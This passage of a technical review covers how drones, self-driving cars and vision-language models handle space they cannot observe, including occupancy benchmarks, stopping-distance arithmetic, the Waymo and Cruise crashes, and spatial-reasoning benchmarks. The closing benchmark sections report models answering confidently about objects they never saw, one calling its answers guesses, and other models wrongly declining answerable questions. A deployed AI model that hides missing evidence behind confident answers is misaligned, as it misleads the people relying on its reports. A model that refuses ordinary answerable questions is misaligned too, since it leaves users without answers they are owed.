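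The independent estimate can also be too optimistic. Suppose one thin pole stands somewhere in a row of 100 hidden voxels, with an equal chance of being in each. Each voxel has a 99% chance of being free, so perfectly calibrated reliabilities would all be 99%, and the whole row would pass ALONE's threshold. Multiplying them gives a 37% chance of a safe crossing, but the true chance is zero because the pole is certain to be in the way.

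So if each of 100 voxels has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all are right can be anything from 0 to 97%. As Janson and colleagues point out, adding the voxels' individual risks of error gives an upper bound on the risk that any of them is wrong, with no assumption about dependence. Here that bound is 100 × 3% = 300%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. To guarantee 97% for the whole path this way, each voxel would need to be 99.97% reliable.

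The planner adds another risk because it favors routes that the map marks as free and reliable, which can include places where the map is missing an obstacle but has a high reliability score. Even if the scores are calibrated over all voxels, they may still be wrong for the voxels the planner selects.

Planning with several complete maps, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' planner does, would solve part of this problem. *FlatLands* (2026) reports that sets of completed floor plans led to safer routes than any single predicted map, including on data from a source not used in training. ALONE already samples maps when it moves its belief, but its planner receives only the most probable map. Planning with the samples would preserve dependencies within a column, but not between distant columns.

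A guarantee requires calibration on whole environments. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) do this for a walking robot that detects chairs and draws a box around each. For each calibration room, they find how much the boxes must be enlarged to cover all the real chairs from every sampled robot position. Conformal prediction then turns these values, one per room, into a margin for new rooms. For 85% safety, the margin was 0.73 m. A version that averaged over positions needed only 0.02 m, because it did not protect against the positions where detection was worst.

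In 30 real room layouts, the robot with the larger margin stayed safe in 90% of trials, while the one with the smaller margin hit a chair in half of them. A margin of 0.73 m could block many passages, but Dixit and colleagues treat only the space that every view so far marks as occupied as blocked, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. The guarantee holds in new rooms only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms and nothing in them moves. ALONE has no comparable guarantee, but it can fly past obstacles that its camera hasn't covered yet.

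### Ten real flights in a static room

Yang and colleagues also flew a real drone indoors among regularly arranged obstacles. It completed all ten flights of 10 m and took depth images at 7.0% of decision steps. This rate was higher than in simulation because they made the drone request images sooner to keep it from hitting the walls of the small room. The result is encouraging, but a drone that succeeds on only 75% of flights would still complete all ten about one time in eighteen.

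The drone also carried a second sensor that tracked its movement from camera images and motion measurements. ALONE frees the depth camera for other tasks between looks, but it needs continuous motion tracking to move its map during that time.

All the simulated test scenes came from the same generators as the training scenes, so the 97% applies to scenes of that kind. The real room also repeated the Lattice pattern. In a forest or a furnished flat, predictions for voxels with a score of 0.97 might be right much less often, and the drone would then request fewer images than it needed.

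The system also limits how long the drone can fly without looking. Without an image, the belief updates after every 3 m of flight or 60° of turning. After at most five such updates, the system forces a look, because it wasn't trained on longer blind stretches. On a straight 50 m flight, this rule alone would force about three looks, compared with the median of seven in Lattice. Because of this limit, the tests don't show whether reliability would fall soon enough to trigger a look on a longer blind flight.

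Only the drone moves in the tests, and Yang and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work. In Lattice, the drone took an image about every 11 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk some 15 m. The reliability map would not flag this movement, because it was learned from scenes in which a free voxel stays free. Its values also don't change with time, so while the drone hovers in place, the space ahead keeps the same reliability value even if somebody walks into it.

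## Road users that a self-driving car cannot see

ALONE's drone flew among stationary obstacles. A self-driving car passes parked vans that may hide people, and a hidden person can be in front of the car a second later. The car has to choose its speed before it knows whether anyone is there.

### What the driving benchmarks leave out

Many driving models turn camera images into a 3D grid of free and filled voxels. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Occ3D*, built two benchmarks for such models. Each voxel has one of three labels, occupied, free or unobserved, and occupied voxels also have a category such as "pedestrian". The labels come from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams:

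1. The program combines the lidar points from a whole recording. It handles moving objects separately so that they don't leave smears.
2. It fills the remaining holes in surfaces.
3. It traces a ray from the sensor to each lidar point. A voxel counts as observed if it reflected a beam or a beam passed through it, much as in OctoMap.
4. It draws a line from the camera to each occupied voxel. The first occupied voxel on the line counts as observed and any behind it as unobserved.

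Steps 3 and 4 produce two visibility masks, one for lidar and one for the cameras. Tian and colleagues score a model only on voxels visible in both. The review *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) also describes leaving out invisible voxels as general practice.

The lidar mask can include the pavement behind a parked van, because the sensor reaches it once the car has driven past. The camera mask still excludes that pavement in frames where the van blocks the view. The dataset may therefore contain the correct label for a hidden area without using it in the score.

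Suppose a scene has 100 filled voxels in view, and a van hides another 200 voxels, of which 40 are filled. Three models make the same prediction for the visible part, with 80 of the 100 filled voxels correct and 10 false alarms. They differ only behind the van:

| Prediction behind the van | IoU, visible voxels | IoU, all voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 30 of the 40 filled voxels, 5 false alarms | 0.73 | 0.71 |
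| All 200 voxels filled | 0.73 | 0.39 |

The benchmark can't distinguish these models. A developer can also apply the mask m to the training loss,

loss = Σ m_v × loss_v / Σ m_v,

where m_v is 1 for a visible voxel and 0 for any other. The space behind the van then contributes nothing, as with the masked indoor scans in the section on 3D-Belief. A masked score does not imply a masked loss, however, so a user has to check how each model was trained.

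The mask is justified because an unmasked score would count reasonable guesses as errors, as with the hidden chairs in an earlier section. Tian and colleagues state that occupancy prediction is not meant to estimate invisible regions. They assign that to semantic scene completion, a related task that usually deals with static scenes. Neither task, then, usually covers a pedestrian who is about to step out from behind a van.

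*Rebenchmarking Unsupervised Monocular 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) uses masks for the opposite purpose, to score occluded voxels as well as visible ones. Its program finds the occluded voxels, which are in the camera's field of view but behind something else, by sending a ray through every image pixel.

Pedestrians are hard for a model to locate even when they are visible. On the Waymo recordings, Tian and colleagues' own model reached an IoU of 68% for road surface and 8% for pedestrians. Size explains part of the gap. A person fills only a few voxels 40 cm wide, so an error of one voxel removes much of the overlap between the predicted and actual shapes.

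### Uncertainty about rare things and hidden things

According to *VoxSAOR* (2026), most occupancy methods still learn a fixed mapping from image features to labels, on the assumption that the features are reliable enough. *VoxSAOR* gives each voxel a stability value, derived from the pattern of categories around it, as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty.

*OCCUQ* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty for each voxel. The estimate is high when the network's internal features are unlike those in training. In the paper's examples, it rose around construction sites with rare road signs, where several simpler measures gave no warning.

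Such a measure is unlikely to flag a pedestrian behind a parked van, because pedestrians and parked vans are both common in training data. The hand behind the shelf in the section on Dreamer is a similar case.

Some systems use uncertainty mainly to save computing time. One version of Tian and colleagues' network further processes only the voxels whose predictions are most uncertain, and *SUG-Occ* (2026) uses uncertainty to guide sparse processing for real-time prediction. Neither use affects the car's speed.

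### A possible pedestrian behind every van

A planner can assume that a hidden area contains a road user instead of predicting whether it does. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier planners that place imagined road users at the edge of the visible area, or in hidden places from which they could reach the car. These planners give the imagined road users speeds based on their type or the local map, then look for a manoeuvre that would be safe if they existed.

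If a car travels at speed v, reacts after a time t and brakes with deceleration a, it stops within a distance

d = vt + v² / (2a).

Solving for the speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

If a car is 10 m from the hidden edge, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², its highest safe speed is −3 + √129 ≈ 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car would still be moving at 30 km/h after those 10 m, because it would cover more than half the distance before the brakes took effect.

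This calculation is for a person who appears when the car is 10 m away. The permitted speed falls to 19 km/h at 5 m and 10 km/h at 2 m, so a car that followed the rule all the way would never get past the van. A usable rule also needs an assumed maximum speed for the hidden person.

Let T be the time the person needs from coming into view to reaching the car's path. If the car is closer than vT, its front gets past before the person arrives. If it is farther away than its stopping distance, it can stop. One of the two is always possible if vT is at least as long as the stopping distance, which means

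v ≤ 2a(T − t).

A person who walks at 1.5 m/s and has 1.5 m to cover needs 1 s, so the car's maximum safe speed is 6 m/s, or 22 km/h. A child running at 3 m/s covers the same distance in 0.5 s, which equals the car's reaction time, so the maximum safe speed is zero. If the car moves over and leaves a gap of 3 m, the running child also needs 1 s, and the maximum is 22 km/h again. The car can therefore slow down less if it steers away.

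Slowing down for a single parked van delays a car by a few seconds, but driving a kilometre lined with parked vans takes 167 s at 22 km/h, compared with 72 s at 50 km/h. Itkina and colleagues consider planners overly conservative if they allow only for the worst case. Assuming instead that hidden space is free can be dangerous.

### Other drivers as sensors

Itkina and colleagues try to infer what is in the hidden space from the behavior of drivers who can see into it. This idea, called "people as sensors", comes from earlier work by Afolabi and colleagues. If a driver brakes sharply, there is probably something ahead. A driver moving at constant speed provides much less information, because the road ahead could be empty or full of moving traffic.

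The method has four steps:

1. For each visible driver, the system takes the position, direction, speed and acceleration over the past second.
2. A network assigns probabilities to 100 learned types of situation and turns each type into an occupancy grid of the 20 × 30 m area ahead of that driver.
3. The system converts the grids into evidential masses and adds them only to cells that the car's own sensors can't see.
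4. Where several drivers provide evidence about the same cell, Dempster's rule combines it.

The network can represent several possibilities at once because it assigns a probability to each type of situation. When one driver held a constant speed, it gave almost equal probability to an open lane and to traffic ahead. Averaging the two would have filled the lane with half-occupied cells.

Step 3 loses part of this advantage. If a driver's grid gives a cell an occupancy probability of p, the system assigns a mass of 0.95p to occupied, 0.95(1 − p) to free and 0.05 to ignorance. When the driver's behaviour reveals nothing about the cell, p is 0.5 and the masses are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05. The cell then looks as if it had strong, conflicting readings, although no sensor has covered it.

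Dempster's rule also treats the drivers as independent sources. If two drivers each suggest a probability of 0.8, the combined value is 0.92. But in a queue, the second driver may have stopped only because the first one did, in which case the second stop adds hardly any evidence about what lies ahead.

Itkina and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a real intersection without traffic lights. The two baselines group similar driver behaviour in simpler ways:

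| Method | Occupied cells correct | Free cells correct | All cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (Afolabi and co-workers' method) | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian mixture | 83.8% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Itkina and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The new method has the best overall score but finds fewer of the occupied cells. Itkina and colleagues point out that the baselines tend to predict "occupied" in hidden regions. The overall scores are nearly the same as those for free cells, so only about 1% to 2% of the cells can be occupied. If 15 of 1,000 hidden cells are occupied, the new method correctly identifies about 41 more free cells than k-means but misses two or three more occupied ones. The car can make faster progress with the new map, but it is more likely to overlook somebody.

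Overall accuracy rises to 77.4% when the best of the three most likely maps is scored, but a car on the road has no way to determine which one that is. The training and test data also come from the same intersection, so the results don't show how well the method works where drivers behave differently.

*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) extends the idea to robots among pedestrians, who may slow down or detour around somebody the robot can't see. The method handles people who have recently disappeared from view and people the robot has not seen at all during its observation window.

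Drivers and pedestrians react only to what they have noticed, so normal traffic is weak evidence that the space behind a van is empty. If a system infers hidden road users from the behaviour of visible ones, it seems safer to let it slow the car down than to let it override the speed limit set in case a pedestrian is hidden.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling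 at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. She had minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not include an impact speed. *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* (Thubron) reports Waymo's claim that, according to a peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

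Waymo's comparison concerns the reaction after the girl came into view. The road safety regulator NHTSA is also investigating the car's behaviour before that. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. (NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas NTSB places it in the queue.)

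The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 m before it. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what those two extra miles per hour meant. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance. Between 17 and 6 mph it fell by

17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9².

The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped a car travelling at 15.9 mph, so a car at 15 mph that first detected the girl from that distance would have stopped before reaching her. The speeds are approximate, though, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

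The other drivers' behaviour would probably have given little sign of a child crossing, because vehicles queued at a stop sign stand still either way. The school, the time of day and the other children were better evidence that somebody might step out from between the vehicles. The documents do not show how Waymo's software treated that space, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its findings.

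### The pedestrian under the car in San Francisco

In the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian long before the collision, but the software lost track of her at the moment of impact. Cruise (2024) published a report on the crash by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data.

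A woman had walked into the road against a red pedestrian signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent reconstructed the following sequence, with times relative to the Cruise car's first contact with her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h in the next lane. |
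| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. The car is about 6.5 m from the point where it will hit her. |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies her correctly for the last time. |
| −0.25 s | It begins to brake and steer because it detects occupied space ahead. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h. |
| +1.8 s | It stops for less than 0.1 s and then drives on. |
| +3.8 s | The traction control system responds to the resistance of her body. |
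| +5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop, having dragged her about 6 m. |

Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility when it planned the Cruise car's path. Exponent lists this omission as a contributing factor. It also concludes that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Braking would have avoided her only if it had started by the moment she landed in the Cruise car's lane.

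Just before the impact, the woman was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that the collision detection system relied on for tracking. They picked up only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. Her recorded track therefore did not match her true position, and the system concluded that the car had hit something with its side.

If the software had classified the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. Because the software classified it as a side collision, the car's response was to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't treat its position as a place to stop.

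A wide-angle camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while she was under the car, but it did not classify them, track them, or connect them with the person it had been tracking seconds earlier. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

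The published analysis doesn't establish whether a learned component caused the tracking error, so this case is not a proven failure of a learned world model. Exponent describes Cruise's module for predicting movement as deep learning, but identifies the incorrect finding of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the published analysis is heavily redacted.

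California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the car's second movement when they met the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators but had not pointed out the dragging. It also found that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Cruise says it changed the software and filed a recall in November.

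A car can have good reason to stay still even when there is only a small chance that somebody is underneath it. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay still if the probability that somebody is underneath is above 0.1%, and it is hard to justify a lower estimate just after the car has hit a person-sized object and lost track of it. Cruise's software was cautious about what the car had hit, since it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, but it relied on a single, wrong estimate of where that object was.

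## Vision-language models asked about what the images do not show

A system can report that its observations don't settle a question rather than rely on a single estimate as Cruise's software did, and a vision-language model can do this in words. It offers no grid or heat map where a user could look up an unobserved region, so the user has only its answers to go on. The test is whether it answers "cannot be determined" when the images don't settle a question. The yes-or-no queries about objects beyond the frame didn't offer that option.

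### What holds in every possible world

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds*, define when that answer is correct. They consider every complete arrangement of a scene that fits the images and call each one a possible world. A claim is

true if it holds in all of these worlds,

false if it holds in none of them,

open if it holds in some but not in others.

Suppose a photo shows two mugs and a cereal box on a table. The box hides a strip of the table wide enough for another mug, so there could be a third mug behind it. The photo is enough to establish that there are at least two mugs, but not whether there are exactly two. A second photo from behind the box would show whether there is a third mug, while another from the front would not.

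The answer also depends on the object's size. If the only part of the table out of view is a strip too narrow for a laptop, and no laptop is visible, then there is no laptop on the table.

This test ignores probability. If a third mug is behind the box in only 1% of such scenes, "exactly two" is still open, and a model that gives it as the most likely answer is marked wrong. The test therefore measures whether a conclusion goes beyond the observations and doesn't measure calibration. It also treats the number of mugs as unlimited whenever one more would fit, so "fewer than ten mugs" counts as open even if the strip has room for only one.

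### Ten tasks and one specially trained model

Wang and colleagues built 5,000 test questions from simulated tabletops, 500 for each of ten tasks. In some, the model judges a claim as true, false or open, or picks the strongest claim the images support. In others, it decides which images a conclusion depends on, or which new image would settle an open claim. An answer with several parts earns credit only if every part is right.

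The paper also introduces WorldFlow, a model trained on 1.2 million questions of the same kind. For every combination of images, it estimates which objects are visible and which parts of the table the images have covered. Its training includes groups of three scenes that look identical from one camera but have different hidden objects. A question is open if its answer differs between two of these scenes, but it may also be open when all three agree, because a fourth scene could have a different answer.

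The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a selection of tasks and models:

| Model | True, false or open | Strongest claim | Which images are needed | First image to add an object | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldFlow (based on Qwen3.5-9B) | 62.0 | 73.6 | 53.6 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the same questions | 41.4 | 53.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4 | 54.8 | 3.6 | 74.0 | 37.4 |
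| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.8 | 47.2 | 5.6 | 81.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.2 | 28.0 | 4.8 | 68.0 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 2.6 | 40.6 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29.6 | 21.6 | 4.4 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 15.1 |

Several strong models do no better on the basic judgement than random guessing among "true", "false" and "open", which would be right a third of the time. They do much better at finding the first image that adds an object to the count, a task that depends only on what is visible. The very low scores for "which images are needed" partly reflect the strict scoring and the answer format. The untrained Qwen model scored zero on this task because the scoring program could not extract both required lists from any of its answers. The scores also don't distinguish needless caution from claims that go too far.

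WorldFlow's lead is inflated because 2,000 of the questions come from rooms it had trained on. It scored 85.2% on those and 50.4% on the 3,000 questions from new rooms. In new rooms, removing its estimate of which parts of the table the images cover hardly affected the two tasks about counting visible objects, but lowered scores by 11 to 12 percentage points on tasks such as choosing the strongest claim. A model evidently benefits from representing the unseen area explicitly when a question depends on it.

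### Hidden objects and confident answers

In a simpler test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, completely hid objects behind furniture in simulated rooms and asked eight models about each hidden object's position, depth or size, with "cannot determine" among the options. GPT-5.4 chose that option in 21.1% of these cases, GPT-5-mini in 8.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash in 51.4%. GPT-4o did best at 63.6%, but it correctly answered only 43.7% of the questions that did have an answer, the lowest score of the eight. It seems to have been more cautious in general rather than better at recognising missing evidence.

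The models usually answered correctly when asked whether the object was visible, so they could answer other questions about it even when they were able to detect that it was hidden. Instructing GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its rate of correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found a similar gap with ordinary photographs and questions that were not only spatial. When eleven models were asked to answer the questions, the eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and the three closed models 16.3%. When the prompt instead asked whether each question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. But the open models also wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the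 closed models 32%, so part of the improvement came from a greater tendency to call any question unanswerable.

The internal activations of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separated answerable from unanswerable questions well even when the model was answering directly (0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Training it to decide explicitly whether to answer or decline before responding raised its share of correct decisions from 57% to 86%. A model may therefore answer confidently even when its activations contain a sign that evidence is missing.

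### Exploring three rooms

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model explore an environment itself, whereas the previous tests used images chosen by someone else. The model starts in one of three connected rooms, each containing four objects. It has up to 20 steps, in which it can turn, go to a visible object, look, or stop. It receives images in the visual version and descriptions such as "chair, front-left, near" in the text version, where it does not have to recognise objects. Afterwards it answers questions about the layout, such as what it would see from the position of the lamp.

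For comparison, the researchers gave the models observations that a scripted explorer had collected. The table shows average scores in percent:

| Model | Images, own exploration | Images, scripted | Text, own exploration | Text, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.6 | 43.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3 | 24.9 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
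| GLM-4.6V | 14.4 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 | – | – | 30.6 | 37.4 |
| People | 96.4 | – | 86.7 | – |

The human scores come from only three people and five scenes of each kind, but the gap between humans and models in the visual version is too wide to dismiss. The scripted explorer for images turns a full circle in each room before moving on and needs about nine steps. The models took 14 to 20 steps and scored lower. GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, before it had finished exploring the room it was in, and often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro scanned its surroundings first, and its score dropped less when it explored for itself.

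### The map at each step

At every step, the researchers also asked the model for a cognitive map, a list with the position and facing direction of each object it had seen so far. In a separate task, the model received an empty floor plan with marked points and had to select those it had not yet observed. They reported these results for the two best models:

| Measure (%) | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
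|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final map | 32.2 | 52.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Positions no worse than one step earlier | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Unobserved points identified (F1) | 53.7 | 70.2 | 64.5 | 79.2 |

Correctness is the average of three scores, for objects' positions, the directions between objects and the way objects face. In the visual version, the score for facing direction was the lowest. Even for objects that had just come into view, GPT-5.2 correctly identified which way they faced only 33.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

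The second row measures stability. An occupancy grid changes a cell only when a new reading reaches it, but these models often replaced an object's position with a less accurate one. A program that estimated positions afresh at every step, with the same typical error, would score a little over 50%, because the new error would be larger about half the time. The visual maps do not score much higher than that, so they preserve earlier estimates poorly.

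The third row is the closest equivalent to the missing nodes in OctoMap because it tests whether the model can tell seen places from unseen ones. If half of the marked points were unobserved, selecting all of them would give a score of 67%, which is higher than GPT-5.2 scored in either version.

### Belief inertia

After the first exploration, the researchers moved or turned four objects and sent the model back to find the changes. They use "belief inertia" for its failure to overwrite an outdated belief after seeing the new arrangement. For a moved object, they compute

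inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where θ is the angle between the remaining error and the direction from the true position to the old estimate, d is the distance between the old and new estimates, and σ is the model's typical position error.

Suppose the model placed a lamp at square 2 along a wall, the lamp now stands at square 6, and the model's new estimate is square 3. The error points straight back towards the old position, so cos θ = 1. With d = 1 and σ = 1, the inertia is 0.61. An estimate of square 7 would give an inertia of almost exactly zero. If the errors were unrelated to the old position, inertia would average about zero. For a turned object, inertia is 1 if the model reports the same direction as before and 0 otherwise.

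| Measure (%) | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects identified (F1) | 68.0 | 82.5 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Turned objects identified (F1) | 14.3 | 23.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Inertia, position | 34.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| Inertia, facing direction | 68.9 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |

The position result is good evidence of inertia, because the errors are biased towards the old position. The larger figures for facing direction are harder to interpret. The models could barely recognise which way an object faced, so they may have kept the old answer because they got very little information from the new image. Under Bayes' rule, it is reasonable to keep a belief when the new evidence is weak. The inertia nearly disappears in the text version, where the description states the direction, so much of the visual inertia may be a problem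 of perception.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) reports the same phenomenon in agents trained on examples and agents trained by reinforcement learning. After acting but before seeing the result, these agents formed a strong but wrong belief about the outcome. The next observation corrected that belief only slightly, and the agents chose their next action based on the old belief.

### Does the model use the map it writes?

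A model might use something like this map when it answers, or it might produce the map only because it is prompted to. Zhang, Huang and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence.

The researchers first gave the models a correct map, and accuracy rose to about 95%. The map format therefore contains enough information to answer the questions, and the models can use a map they are given. This result does not show whether they use maps they make themselves.

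The researchers then had the models write out their maps before answering, and accuracy fell slightly. They conclude that the internal belief is richer than the written map, and call the difference an "externalization gap". But the model could also answer from its whole record of observations without forming any overall map, in which case a faulty written map would only interfere.

Models with better maps answered more questions correctly. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.47 in the text version and 0.57 to 0.65 in the visual one, so map quality accounts for about 17% to 42% of the variation in scores. A cluttered room or a missed object would lower both map quality and scores, even if the model never used the map. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause, and treat the map as a diagnostic aid.

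A stronger test would change one object in the model's own map and check whether the related answers change while the others stay the same. Without such a test, a wrong map is a useful sign that answers about the same room may be wrong, but weak evidence of how the model reached them.

### Newer models: guessing or declining

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in scans of real rooms, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which are several generations newer than the models in *Theory of Space*. Each model moved between photographs for up to 40 steps and then answered several questions, with "cannot determine" as an option. It kept only the first image and the last eight, plus a written record of its movements. For 63 questions, the researchers had removed every view of the object concerned.

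| Model (%) | Overall score | Random walk | Ideal route | Answerable questions attempted | Correct when attempted | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 80.9 | 95.3 | 67.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 86.9 | 60.8 | 87.1 | 84.1 |
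| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 54.0 | 67.5 | 72.4 | 55.3 | 44.4 |

The second column gives each model's score when it answers from a random walk, and the third gives its score from the shortest route past all the relevant objects. The random walk has an advantage because the model sees all its images at once. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to the same nine images, Opus's own route beat it by 12 points and Sol's beat it by 26. The best new models thus explore better than chance, but they still score 12 to 21 points lower on their own routes than on the shortest one.

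Opus has the highest score and never declined an unanswerable question. In 37.4% of its explorations it noted that it had not seen an object and then answered anyway, in one case calling its answers "guesses". The scoring encourages guessing. If a question is unanswerable with probability p, declining scores p on average, while a blind guess among four options scores (1 − p)/4. Declining is therefore better only if p is above 0.2, and only about one question in fifteen was unanswerable. Opus's failure to decline doesn't show that it can't recognise missing evidence, but a robot that received only its final answers would get no warning that evidence was missing.

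Terra declined 84.1% of the unanswerable questions, but also 39% of the answerable ones, partly because it no longer had some of the images. Once the relevant images had dropped out of its context, it declined 71.1% of the questions about them and was right on 89% of those it still answered. In Terra's case, the requested maps matched this behaviour. It correctly placed 91.4% of the objects in its remaining images, but only 14.6% of those it had seen only in dropped ones. Terra's "cannot determine" can therefore mean either that it never saw the object or that it no longer has the image. A robot would need to know which, because only the first calls for exploring somewhere new.

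The rooms in this benchmark never change, so the results don't show whether the newer models also hold on to outdated beliefs.
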